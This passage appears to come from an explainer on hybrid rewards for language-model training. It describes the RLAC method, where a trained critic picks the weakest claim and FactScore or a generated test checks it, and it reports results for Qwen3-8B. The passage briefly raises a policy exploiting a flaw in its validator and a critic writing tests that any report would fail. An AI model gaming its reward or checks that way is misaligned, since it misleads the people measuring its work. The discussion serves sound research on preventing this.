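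### Letting code settle the critic's objections

In a hybrid reward, an external validator can sometimes check a critic's objection, so the critic doesn't always have to persuade a judge. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name the one thing in an answer most likely to be wrong, and a validator checked it. For biographies, the validator was FactScore, which compares claims with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposed a test and software ran it. If the answer failed the check, the critic received a reward of 1 and the policy received 0. If the answer passed, or if the critic's objection was invalid, the critic received 0.

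This saves checks, because the validator doesn't have to examine every claim. With Qwen3-8B as both policy and critic, training on eight-sentence biographies gave these results:

| Method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct (FactScore) | Calls to the validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
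| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic has to improve along with the policy. At the start, about a third of the claims were wrong, so checking a claim at random would often have exposed an error. By the end, only about one in nine was wrong. Wu and colleagues found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one, in line with Google DeepMind's preliminary result. The number of validator calls doesn't include the compute used to run and train the critic, which grows with the critic's size.

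An alarmed tone doesn't help the critic, because the validator checks only the claim. But the same tool, FactScore, supplied both the training reward and the final score, so if the policy exploited a weakness in it, the result would look like an improvement. Although the biographies are free-form text, the validator can look up an answer for each claim.

The critic for the sales reports could choose the claim that looks weakest and write a script to test it. If a report blames a price rise, the script can check whether the price rose before revenue fell, and whether products with no price rise also lost revenue. The programmatic checks would then cover parts of the conclusion that no developer had written a test for. Someone still has to make sure the test matches the claim, since a critic could write one that any report would fail. When a script can't test whether the report has overlooked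 a better explanation, the judge has to assess the objection.
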